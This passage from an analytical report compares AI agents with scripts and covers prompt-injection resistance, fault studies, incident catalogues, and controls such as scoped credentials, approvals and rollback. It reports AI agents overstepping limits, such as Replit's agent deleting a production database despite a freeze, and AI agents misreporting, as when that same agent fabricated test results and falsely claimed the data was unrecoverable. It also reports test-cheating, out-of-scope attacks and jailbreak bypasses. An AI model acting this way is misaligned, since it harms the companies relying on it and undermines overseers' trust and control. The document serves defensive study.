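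Measured progress has still been substantial. Within seven months of OpenAI's concession, Anthropic reported that, without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of 129 browser scenarios with Opus 5, down from 81 with Opus 4.8. But resistance does not simply rise with capability, so a company that upgrades to a more capable model may get a less resistant one. Claude Mythos 5, among Anthropic's most capable models, failed in 71 of the same scenarios, while the smaller Sonnet 5 failed in nine.

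These positions are compatible, because David C is writing about what anyone can guarantee and the tests measure how often attacks work. A success rate of 2 per cent within 15 attempts may be acceptable for an agent that sorts a mailbox, but it is too high for one that can send $200,000 to any account. One successful attack is enough to lose the money, and an attacker has good reason to keep trying. Any guarantee about that payment has to come from rules enforced outside the model, as in CaMeL, and it covers only what those rules cover.

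Even so, such a design is not fully equivalent to a parameterised query. A database protected from SQL injection will still store a false delivery date, which the query isn't meant to prevent. But an agent may have to decide whether to believe the date and pay for the goods. A rule about account numbers cannot make that decision, so a dishonest supplier who understands this can lie about the delivery and leave the bank details alone.

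## Whether agents fail in a new way or only more often

A supplier who lies about a delivery date can fool a clerk or an agent, and a script will pay for missing goods if someone has marked them as received. Agents may therefore fail in the same ways as people and software, only more often. If so, companies need more of the testing and supervision they already do. But if agents also fail in a new way, some of that work won't make agents trustworthy, no matter how much of it companies do.

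### The argument for a difference in kind

Engineers use the word assurance for the evidence that justifies confidence in a system. For the payment script, it comes from reading the code, testing each branch and repeating the tests after every change. The case for a difference in kind has two premises:

1. The assurance of conventional automation relies on behaviour that someone specified in advance.
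2. Nobody specifies an agent's actions in advance.

It follows that this assurance does not transfer to agents.

Specification matters because it lets engineers generalise from a test. If the script pays an invoice in yen correctly, an engineer can see in the code that the same branch handles every invoice in yen. A correct payment by an agent shows only that the agent succeeded on that run, with that context.

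Code review and testing rely on a specification, but some other safeguards do not. A backup can restore deleted records no matter what deleted them, and a bank's payment limit blocks a large transfer whether a script, an agent or a thief requested it. The argument therefore applies only to safeguards that depend on knowing what a program will do.

An agent's actions can be determined even though nobody specified them. Horace He, for example, got a model to repeat its answers exactly, but no developer wrote those answers down, and nobody can reliably read them off the billions of numbers that make up a model. Developers do specify an agent's harness, tools and permissions. An agent whose only tools read invoices and forward them to a clerk cannot pay anyone. Developers leave open the choice among permitted actions, which is narrow for that agent and vast for one with a command line and full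 access to a company's servers.

Spam filters learned their rules from examples before agents did, but a spam filter can only label a message as spam or not, and conventional code decides what happens next. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists five features that distinguish agents from conventional machine learning: agents act over many steps, reach other systems through tools, run for long periods between human checks, interact with other agents, and meet situations their designers did not anticipate.

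AWS's DNS automation also took many steps, changed other systems, ran without human checks and had several interacting components. The only trait that comes close to distinguishing agents from scripts is that agents face unanticipated situations. Scripts face them too, but they run steps that someone wrote for another situation, whereas an agent can put together new ones.

### Agents also fail as ordinary software

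When an agent fails because it cannot connect to a database, the cause is not a bad decision. If most agent failures are like this, the argument applies to only a small share of them.

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, examined faults in 40 well-known open-source Python projects on GitHub for building or running agents. They collected 13,602 closed bug reports and completed code changes, then drew a random sample of 385 faults in proportion to the types of project: 234 from frameworks, 75 from libraries, 39 from tools and 37 from applications. Two of the researchers sorted the sample into 34 types of fault under four headings, though the published counts for the headings add up to 370, not 385.

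| Part of the system | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | Installation fails on Windows because a required library does not support it |
| Reasoning and control | 86 | The agent cannot find a template because its settings contain a wrong file path |
| Context and memory | 67 | Projects with Cyrillic file names will not download |
| Tools and integration | 62 | A database connection breaks because of a wrong path in its settings |

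Even the heading "reasoning and control" includes faults unrelated to a model's reasoning, such as a wrong file path. The most common of the 361 causes the researchers coded was a mismatch between data formats (28.0 per cent). Dependency drift, in which an outside library changes and breaks the programs that use it, was second (21.9 per cent), followed by the complexity of managing state (14.1 per cent) and changes in the interface to the model (11.6 per cent). Odd behaviour by the agent, such as repeating steps or ignoring its role, made up only 6.8 per cent of the coded symptoms.

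Shah and colleagues conclude that agent failures differ fundamentally from those of traditional software. Their own figures don't support that conclusion well, since most of the causes they report also occur in conventional software such as payroll systems. Their stronger argument is that an agent has more places where formats can clash, because a model writes loosely structured text while the programs that receive it require an exact format.

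The sample also favours conventional faults. The researchers tried to remove reports that nobody could reproduce, which they treated as noise. If an agent renewed a subscription once and left it alone on the next run, a report of it would probably not have reached the sample. Most of the sample came from frameworks, whose developers repair code rather than a model's decisions. The researchers asked 145 practitioners to review the categories, and 122 said the categories broadly matched their experience. But one practitioner wrote that many of the failures they saw were logically wrong outputs that looked correct.

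*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) separates an agent's own mistakes from faults around it. In its example, a tool call may fail because the agent invented an argument (an agentic failure), because the API is down (non-agentic), or because the API returned a malformed response that the agent did not check (mixed). Of 1,196 failures extracted from GitHub, 51.7 per cent were agentic, 47.5 per cent non-agentic and 0.8 per cent mixed. The most common type was a fault in an external API or tool (26.3 per cent), followed by an agent's misuse of a tool (14.9 per cent).

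Li and colleagues also classified 397 failures described in research papers. Planning failures made up 8.1 per cent of these but 0.7 per cent of the GitHub cases. They warn against treating these shares as true failure rates, because the shares depend on what people notice and report. Unlike an outage, which produces an error message, a poor plan may leave nothing to put in a bug report. They also excluded software defects that did not involve an agent's workflow, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of Shah and colleagues.

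Whether a failure is agentic can affect where developers fix it. Li and colleagues inspected 50 failures more closely and found a visible fix for 17. Ten of the 17 were non-agentic, and developers had fixed all of them outside the agent. The other seven were agentic, and developers had fixed four of them in the agent itself. Conventional testing works as well on an agent's file paths and API calls as on a script's, but engineers can't use it to find out what the agent will choose to do once those parts work.

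### Conventional programs also have races, hidden state and injection flaws

Conventional programs do not always do what their developers specified. The AWS outage depended on the timing of two processes, a script's result can depend on an undeclared time zone, and SQL injection lets an outsider change a command. Some attacks go further than prompt injection usually does. An attacker who writes past the end of a program's allotted memory can sometimes make it run any code.

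Engineers can fix these defects, however, without removing the program's function. A parameterised query stops SQL injection and still finds the supplier. AWS can fix its race condition and still update DNS records automatically. But a company pays for an agent because it can choose steps that nobody programmed, based on plain text. The same process that lets an agent work out what "total_payable" means also lets it infer that renewing a subscription would help. Engineers can train the model to choose better and restrict what it can do, but they can't remove the choice altogether without turning the agent into a script.

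This is the best reason to call the difference one of kind, although the boundary is not sharp. An engineer could in principle read the program that CaMeL writes for a task before it runs, as with a script. Some companies also run decades-old software that no current employee understands, and trust it because it has worked for years. A company that replaces such software with an agent loses less assurance than one that replaces a script its engineers understand.

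The two kinds of weakness can also combine. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how US government evaluators found conventional security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that seemed unexploitable until the evaluators combined them with a method for hijacking the agent.

### People also guess, drift and fall for tricks

A clerk may guess a missing currency, get used to breaking a rule, or believe a fraudulent email about a new bank account. Nobody specifies a clerk's actions line by line either, yet companies trust clerks with payments, relying on training, supervision, spending limits and rules that require a second person's approval. Assurance is therefore still possible when behaviour is unspecified, but it has to resemble what companies use for staff more than what they use for scripts.

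Controls designed for human staff rely partly on people being slow. A clerk who starts deleting the wrong records may take long enough for a colleague to notice, whereas the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. In 60 of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, someone could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and in 54 of these the agent was acting largely on its own. But speed does not distinguish agents from conventional software, as Knight Capital's 45 minutes of trading showed.

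A company hires clerks one at a time, but it can also start a thousand copies of an agent in an evening, and those copies share the same weaknesses. Suppose a fraudulent email that fools one clerk in 20 goes to 1,000 companies. About 50 will pay. Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same agent, and the email's wording has a 1 in 20 chance of working on its model. The average is still 50, but probably either almost none of the companies will pay or almost all of them will. The fraudster can also test different wordings on a private copy of the agent and send only one that works.

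Real agents would fall somewhere between these cases, because their contexts differ and sampling adds variation. Shared weaknesses are also easier to correct, because a developer who finds one can fix every copy of the agent at once, while retraining every human clerk would take longer.

Accountability is harder to establish for an agent than for a clerk or a script. A clerk can explain a decision, and the risk of losing the job over it encourages care. If a script pays the wrong supplier, investigators can ask the developer why the rule was there. An agent faces no such risk, and its explanation after the event is weak evidence. Responsibility may lie with the company that trained the model, the company that built the harness, the employer that granted access, or the employee who set the task. Wang and colleagues argue that whoever configured the agent is partly responsible, because that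 person decided what users could see, stop or undo. They also found that the person who delegated a task, the person it harmed and the person who had to repair the damage were often different people.

Agents thus make some of the same errors as people, but they work at the speed of software and can be copied like it. Companies have controls for human error and for software, but a second approver helps less if it is another copy of the same agent.

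### Whether better models will remove the problem

Newer models break rules less often in some tests. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In its safety overview, OpenAI also describes Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope.

Simulated security tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had the opposite result. With its protective cyber classifiers switched off, GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks outside its authorised scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI and AISI both warn that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

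Both results can be right, because the tasks and safeguards were different. A model may overstep less often in everyday coding and more often in particular security tasks, so its average rate in ordinary work is a poor guide to unusual situations. More capable models also do not reliably behave better. AISI tested five models on other security tasks and found rule-breaking in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs, with no clear link to capability, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

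Consistency has improved more slowly than accuracy in Rabanser and colleagues' tests, but a new model can completely change the result on a particular task. In another AISI test, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). All three models had perfect outcome consistency, so the test shows a large gain in ability but gives little evidence of how the newer models behave on tasks they can only sometimes complete.

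Resistance to deliberate misuse has similarly improved but remains incomplete. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes tests in which AISI's experts looked for a general way round a model's safety rules. Finding one took minutes with one generation of models and several hours with a later one, but the experts could still bypass every system they tested. These attacks came from a model's own user, not from instructions hidden in documents.

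Better models can make the difference in kind unimportant for some work without removing it. If a future agent makes only one mistake in a million invoices, a company that pays small bills may have no reason to care that the agent's actions are still unspecified. Doctors prescribe some medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. Companies could trust an agent on similar grounds, but a trial is informative only if later cases resemble those in it. A fraudster will look for invoices that don't, and a new version of the model may behave differently from the one in the trial.

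### Twelve types of failure at two levels of autonomy

If agents failed in an entirely new way, a catalogue of failures would need new categories for them. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University came close to testing this. They searched two public collections, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They looked for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they read the reports behind 950 records and excluded those that involved no agent, no actual harm, or no failure in the interaction with people, leaving 695 incidents.

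Two researchers developed categories from 200 randomly chosen incidents and revised them with the rest of the team over more than 16 rounds. They coded 139 incidents independently to check their agreement, which was good, and divided the rest between them. An incident could belong to several of the 12 categories. The researchers also rated autonomy as low in the 453 incidents where a person took part in each contribution the system made, and high in the 242 where the system worked on its own between points of human involvement.

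All 12 types of failure occurred at both levels, but they took different forms.

| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Users misunderstand the system's role | Chatbots on Meta's platform claimed to be licensed therapists | A support agent at Cursor, signing as "Sam", told customers about a company policy that did not exist |
| The system does more than the user asked | An image tool lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional photo | A coding agent published a post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code |
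| Users cannot control the system | An Alexa speaker played loud music at 2 a.m. until police unplugged it | Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database despite an explicit ban on changes |
| Nobody has time to intervene | Apple Intelligence announced the winner of a darts final before the match | A financial company's agent exported 45,000 customer records with no approval step |

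Failures at low autonomy were often outputs a person could still reject, such as a false claim or a bad picture, while failures at high autonomy were more often actions that had already changed files, accounts or someone else's affairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the same model can fail differently on the same task, depending on how much it does between human checks and whether anyone can undo the result. They say that lowering autonomy changes the form of the failures but does not prevent them.

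This is only weak evidence that agents fail in familiar ways. The researchers built their categories from a collection in which nearly two thirds of the incidents had low autonomy, and they acknowledge that this may explain why the rest required no new categories. The collection also spans 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy incidents come mostly from the later years, so changes in the products may account for some of the contrast.

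More importantly, the study does not compare agents with conventional automation. Its definition of an agent includes Tesla's Autopilot in 2016 and an Australian telecommunications company's bot, dated 2018 in the database, that kept sending out technicians by mistake. Some of these systems had no language model, and both levels of autonomy mix different technologies.

### Why incident counts do not settle the question

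The 242 high-autonomy incidents cannot be converted into a failure rate because nobody has counted the runs they came from. That number of incidents would be alarming in 10,000 runs but reassuring in ten billion. The databases also collect only incidents involving AI and algorithms, so they will not usually include a conventional backup script that silently copies nothing for a month. An agent's unwanted purchase of eggs, however, may make the news. For both agents and conventional automation, the data omit failures that a company catches internally or that nobody notices.

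Even the count of published incidents is incomplete. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the study. If the unchecked records were similar, the search missed about 230 incidents in all. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the gap affects the count of failures more than their classification.

### A fair comparison on the same task

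A fair comparison would give a script and an agent the same invoices, the same company rules and the same permissions, and reset the database before each run. A competent developer would write the script, and both systems would have the same clerk to refer problems to. Suppose that a test with 1,000 invoices produced these invented results:

| Result | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pays correctly | 800 | 960 |
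| Stops or asks the clerk | 190 | 20 |
| Pays wrongly and reports no error | 10 | 20 |

If failure means not completing the task correctly, the script fails on 20 per cent of invoices and the agent on 4 per cent. If it means making a wrong payment, the agent fails twice as often as the script. Which system is better depends on the cost of each kind of failure. If the clerk's help costs $20 per invoice, the agent is cheaper only if a wrong payment costs less than $340 on average.

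The choice of invoices could also reverse the result. A script may handle 1,000 invoices in a standard format without a mistake, but the agent will do better on a more varied set. Evaluators would have to draw the invoices from real work and report results for fraudulent ones separately, because an attacker decides how many of those arrive. They would also need to repeat the test, reword the requests, and record how much of the harm someone could undo. They could give the same invoices to clerks to find out whether agents make more mistakes than people.

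Wang and colleagues propose a related test that keeps the model and task the same but varies how much the agent does before a person checks it. Evaluators would then ask whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone each failure, and who else it affected. Running a script through the same test would show which failures come from the agent's choices and which would happen to any program with the same access and as little supervision.

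The comparison should also include how well each system's failures can be repaired. If all ten of the script's wrong payments came from a missing currency conversion, a developer could correct the code and expect none of them in the next 1,000 invoices. The agent's 20 wrong payments might have several causes, and a new instruction that prevents some of them could change its behaviour on invoices it used to handle correctly. Evaluators should therefore rerun the whole set after each repair and count both new and remaining failures.

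## What happens to testing, permissions and recovery

If the agent gets every invoice right when the evaluators rerun the invoice set after a repair, that result puts an upper limit on how often the agent is likely to fail, but it can still fail. Besides testing, companies rely on retries, credentials, written rules, approvals, logs and backups. Engineers developed these safeguards for programs whose steps they knew, and agents undermine some of them much more than others.

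### How much a clean test shows

If an agent fails on a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails 1 per cent of the time has only about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). Evaluators who see 300 successful runs in a row can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

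Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. After n clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, where the 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. Thirty clean runs give a limit of about 10 per cent, and the exact formula gives a limit of 95 per cent after a single clean run. If one of the 300 runs fails, the limit rises from 1 to about 1.6 per cent.

The same calculation applies to repairs. An engineer can usually confirm that a bug in a script is gone by running one test once. If an agent made a certain mistake in 2 per cent of runs, the engineer needs about 150 runs without it to be equally confident that the rate has fallen at all, because an unrepaired agent would often pass a shorter test by luck.

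The runs also have to be independent. An evaluator who runs an agent 100 times on each of three invoices has 300 runs but learns almost nothing about other invoices, because repeated runs of one task tend to end the same way. A better test uses 300 different invoices drawn at random from real work.

The limit holds only for conditions like those in the test. Pan and colleagues say that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. If the company switches to a new model, its 300 runs will have tested only the old one. The runs also don't measure the risk from a dishonest supplier who tries different wordings until one works, because the supplier is searching for the cases a random sample is likely to miss.

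Tests also need to check for actions that nobody requested. A test that checks only whether the invoice was paid would pass an agent that also renewed a subscription. Evaluators can catch this by comparing the whole database before and after each run, and by checking the messages the agent sent to outside systems.

Some failures are too rare for ordinary testing to catch reliably. A mistake that happens once in 10,000 runs has a 3 per cent chance of appearing in 300 runs. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend accelerated testing, which concentrates on conditions where failures are more likely or more severe, such as corrupted memory, planted instructions and faulty tools. This finds weaknesses sooner, but the failure rate it measures does not apply to everyday work.

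Even accelerated tests cannot establish the level of safety some industries require. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophic error, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Aviation engineers must therefore also analyse the design, and Rabanser and colleagues note that the regulator requires flight-critical software to run deterministically.

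Engineers can analyse a limit outside the model this way, even though they can't analyse the agent's choices. If the payment system's code rejects every account not in the supplier register, they can cover anything the model might request by reading the code and running a few tests. This works only if the agent has no other way to access the money, so OpenAI advises testing plausible ways round a control as well as its normal operation.

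### Retries and duplicate actions

Conventional programs often retry failed requests. Suppose a script submits a payment to a supplier and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The script can't determine whether the payment went through. If it did, retrying the request pays the supplier twice.

Engineers avoid this by making operations idempotent, so that repeating one has no further effect. Setting a customer's credit limit to $5,000 is idempotent, but raising it by $5,000 is not. A payment is not naturally idempotent, so many payment APIs accept an idempotency key, a unique identifier that the caller attaches to the request. If the API receives the same key again, it returns the first result and makes no second payment.

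Idempotency keys prevent duplicate payments only if a retry repeats the original request with the same key. A harness that automatically resends a failed call usually does this. But if the harness passes the error to the model, the model chooses a new action. It might request the payment again with a new key, split it into two, or use another available payment tool. The API treats these as separate, valid requests. The agent may also pay an invoice, lose the record of the payment when its context is compacted, and pay the invoice again an hour later.

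A safer key comes from the business event rather than the individual request. The payment system could, for example, combine the supplier's registration number with the invoice number and refuse to pay that combination twice. The agent can then retry in any way without paying twice, provided it can't change those two numbers. If it misreads invoice 1042 as 1024, the check will miss the duplicate, so the numbers should come from the company's own record of the invoice.

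Agents can also keep trying for too long. Pan and colleagues list unlimited retries among agent failures. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical case in which agents repeatedly revise their plans and hand unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Conventional retries can cause similar overloads, as AWS found when its virtual servers tried to recover. A limit on the number of calls will stop both kinds of overload, but an agent's limit has to cover the whole task, because an agent that has used up its attempts with one tool may move to another.

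### Credentials for a program that chooses its own calls

A credential can allow far more than a script does with it. A script that only adds web domains may run for years without causing harm, even if its token also permits deleting databases, because the script's code acts as a second limit. The agent at PocketOS had no such limit, so it could do anything the token permitted.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give another invented example. A company lets an agent install security updates and gives it write access to nearly all files on its devices. An employee outside the IT department asks the agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the update and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow the deletion even though the employee's would not.

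Removing unnecessary permissions would help in both cases, but an agent that does varied work may need many permissions over a month and only a few for any one task. Task-scoped authority therefore grants access separately for each task. In the arrangement OpenAI describes, the employee's request creates a task token that identifies the employee and the agent and can record the permitted purpose. The harness exchanges this token for a short-lived credential limited to a specific resource and action, and the authority expires when the task ends. OpenAI also recommends keeping credentials outside the context so that the model cannot copy them into a message or another tool call.

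For the invoice agent, such a credential might permit one payment of up to $4,800 to one registered supplier before 5 p.m. The payment system checks these conditions at every request. If it checked them only at the start, the agencies point out, an attacker who later gained control of the agent could use a permission that should no longer apply.

Software can't determine from a credential what the employee intended, so the company has to turn that intention into conditions the software can check. A rule that every payment must match an approved purchase order would have blocked the subscription renewal, but it would also block some legitimate payments, such as one for an emergency repair. OpenAI advises pausing in such cases to get approval rather than quietly widening the agent's access.

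Permissions can also grow without anyone requesting it. OpenAI warns that a connector approved when it could only read data may gain the ability to change data after an update. A script won't use the new function until a developer writes code for it, but an agent may start using it as soon as it appears in the tool descriptions. New functions should therefore stay off until someone reviews them. Even with narrow credentials, a company needs limits on totals and combinations of actions, because individually permitted actions can cause harm together.

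### The Replit code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period during which nobody may change the software. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent reportedly deleted a live production database during the freeze, despite repeated instructions not to make changes. It also reportedly fabricated test results and data.

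The agent told Lemkin that it could not restore the data, according to Fortune (2025), but Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces that the rollback did work. A user who believed the agent might have given up on the data.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The deletion is therefore much more certain than the agent's explanation, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Like the PocketOS confession, that explanation is text the model generated afterwards.

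Software teams can enforce a code freeze by having the system that stores their code reject every change until a certain date, so a developer who forgets the freeze gets an error message. Lemkin's freeze appears to have been only an instruction to the agent. That instruction could make a deletion less likely, but nothing in the database enforced it.

Replit responded by limiting what the agent could do. Masad said the company had begun to separate development databases from production databases automatically, "to prevent this categorically". An agent without access to the production database cannot change it, even if it disregards its instructions. Replit also announced a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes without the agent making them.

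Separating development from production doesn't remove every risk, because finished work eventually reaches production. An agent could write a faulty database update in development that deletes customer records when someone applies it to the live data. But a person or a test has another chance to catch the error before that happens, and Lemkin did not have that chance.

Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority like an untrusted service account's. Written instructions are still useful for matters that software can't easily check, such as how to word a letter to a late-paying customer. But if breaking a rule could destroy a company's data, the company needs to enforce the rule with a technical limit as well as write it down.

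### Approval when requests multiply

Many companies would address the Replit problem by making the agent ask before each change. An approval works if the person understands the request, has time to check it and is willing to refuse. This is easier with one software release a week than with an agent that asks dozens of times an hour.

The 93 per cent approval rate in Claude Code does not show how closely users read the requests. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Some of them had apparently replaced approving each action with watching the agent and stepping in, so the change was not simply a loss of interest.

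Research on other kinds of warning shows the loss of attention more directly. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) examined reminders that a medical records system showed to clinicians. Clinicians were about 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during a patient's visit, and less likely still when reminders were repeated.

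Reviewers also tend to miss rare problems. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to find a target object in cluttered images, a task similar to checking luggage. Participants missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Approving payments is a different task, so the exact figures may not carry over, but someone reviewing an agent that is right 99 per cent of the time is in a similar position. A more accurate agent's remaining mistakes could be harder to catch.

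The most practical remedy is for agents to request approval less often. A reviewer with an hour a day can spend 30 seconds on each of 120 requests or ten minutes on each of six. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, and say the system's designers or operators should decide which actions those are. An agent that decides when to ask may fail to ask because of the same mistake that makes approval necessary.

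OpenAI recommends that approval requests show the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. A reviewer can assess little from "Allow use of the payments tool?" but could spot a possible fraud in "Pay $4,800 to an account added yesterday." A company can also check whether its reviewers are paying attention by occasionally inserting a request they should refuse, as airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans.

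### What logs and rollback can recover

A log and a copy of the code are often enough to explain why a script failed. An agent's log can show which tools it used and what they returned, but not reliably why it chose them, so investigators need more information. OpenAI's minimum record includes who started the task, the relevant context and policy, each action and its destination, any approvals, and the effect. Without the context, an engineer can't rerun the model from the point just before the failure.

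Such logs are long and repetitive, and they may contain private information that the company must protect. They are useful as evidence only if the agent cannot alter them. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete audit records until a person reviews it. They also recommend comparing an agent's reports with system logs.

Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. It works equally well for a script and an agent if the damage is inside the system and a good copy survives outside the agent's reach. The Stack quotes Masad as saying that Replit's backups offered a "one-click restore" of the entire project state. But restoring everything can also remove good work. If an agent made one bad change in the morning and employees made 50 good ones in the afternoon, returning to the state before the bad change would undo all 51.

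An agent often works across several systems, and a restored database does not change what happened elsewhere.

| What the agent did | What the company can do | What it may be unable to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted records | Restore a separate backup | Changes made after the backup |
| Paid the wrong account | Ask the bank to recall the payment | Money the recipient has already moved |
| Sent customer data to an outsider | Block further access and replace leaked passwords | The outsider's copy |
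| Signed a contract | Cancel it under its terms | Fees and obligations already due |

Disclosure is the hardest of these to repair. OpenAI points out that reading sensitive data may leave a system unchanged, but nobody can reliably undo the disclosure of that data. A company that relies on rollback may therefore treat read access as harmless when it should be among the most restricted permissions.

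Someone also has to notice the failure in time. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions would help a customer whose website stops working, but not one whose agent deletes audit records that nobody opens for years. How long an action stays reversible should depend on how long people usually take to discover that kind of mistake.

During an incident, responders need to be able to both stop an agent's tasks and revoke its credentials, and they should practise this before an emergency. OpenAI notes that ending a task might not cancel a token that another service already holds, while revoking a credential does not stop work already in progress.

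### The advice of six cyber agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its five partner agencies published their guidance on 1 May. It contains more than 100 recommendations, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*. The agencies recommend deploying agents in stages and increasing their autonomy only after continued evaluation.

Their most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. They also advise companies to consider other solutions for repetitive work, including eliminating processes of little value. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency.

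An obvious objection is that this gives up much of the reason for having agents, since a company gains little from one that is allowed to sort harmless files but not to see a customer's record or prepare a payment. The legal analysis on Mondaq makes a milder version of this objection, suggesting that the recommendations be weighed against business priorities and the pace of innovation. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in wider use, also warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push users towards tools with less oversight.

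Less value may be lost than the objection implies. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* says that agents usually provide the most value on tasks that are repeatable, time-consuming and verifiable. Many such tasks are low-risk. But repeatable tasks are also the easiest to script, so agents have the greatest advantage over scripts when a task follows the same outline each time but its documents vary.

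The guidance as a whole is also less strict than its strictest sentence. MeriTalk describes low-risk work as a starting point before organisations move on to more critical applications. The text partly supports this reading. Its conclusion tells organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, and it discusses at length how to approve high-impact actions, which would have little purpose if agents were never involved in them. But the introduction says to use agents "only" for low-risk tasks, and the agencies do not specify what evidence would justify moving beyond them.

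Companies can also lower the risk of a task by dividing it between an agent and a person. For example, an agent without the power to send money can still do most of the time-consuming work by reading invoices, gathering the relevant emails and preparing a payment for a clerk to send. It still handles confidential documents, so it would not meet the agencies' "non-sensitive" condition. The company can reduce the risk that the agent discloses these documents by restricting where it may send information.

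### Fixed workflows with model steps

A company can use a fixed workflow as a middle option between a script and an agent that plans freely. A developer writes the sequence of steps in advance, and the code calls a model only at certain points. To process an invoice, for example, conventional code opens the file and uses the model to extract the supplier, amount and currency. The code then checks the format, finds the purchase order, compares the amounts and either pays the invoice or sends it to a clerk.

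The model can still misread the amount, and text hidden in the invoice can still influence what it extracts. But it can't renew a subscription or search for another credential, because the workflow has no step for either. The developer can test the extraction step separately on thousands of old invoices, give it no permissions, and retry it safely, since reading an invoice twice changes nothing. The agencies also recommend explicit control flows to keep an agent within its authorised actions.

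The best-known direct evidence comes from programming. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) described a workflow that always located the code to change, generated several possible repairs and used tests to select one. The model never chose the next stage. The workflow solved 96 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, or 32 per cent, at an average cost of only $0.70 each. This was a better result than any open-source agent had achieved at the time.

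That result does not show that fixed workflows are generally better. Some commercial agents scored higher even then, and agents that plan their own steps have since solved a much larger share of similar problems using newer models. Programming tasks also suit a fixed workflow unusually well, because nearly every repair involves finding the fault, changing the code and testing the change.

In other comparisons, CaMeL completed somewhat fewer tasks than an ordinary agent but had much stronger protection against injection, and the rule-based gate that tracked completed steps was less reliable when the wording was unfamiliar. Neither experiment isolates the difference between fixed steps and free planning, so a company would learn more by comparing both designs on its own invoices with the same model.

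The workflow will send more cases to people. It stops if an invoice is $400 higher than its purchase order, whereas an agent might find in the correspondence that a buyer agreed to a delivery charge. The company could combine the two by letting the workflow pay ordinary invoices and sending the exceptions to an agent that can read the correspondence but cannot pay. The agent would give the clerk the buyer's email and a recommendation, and the clerk would decide whether to pay the extra $400.
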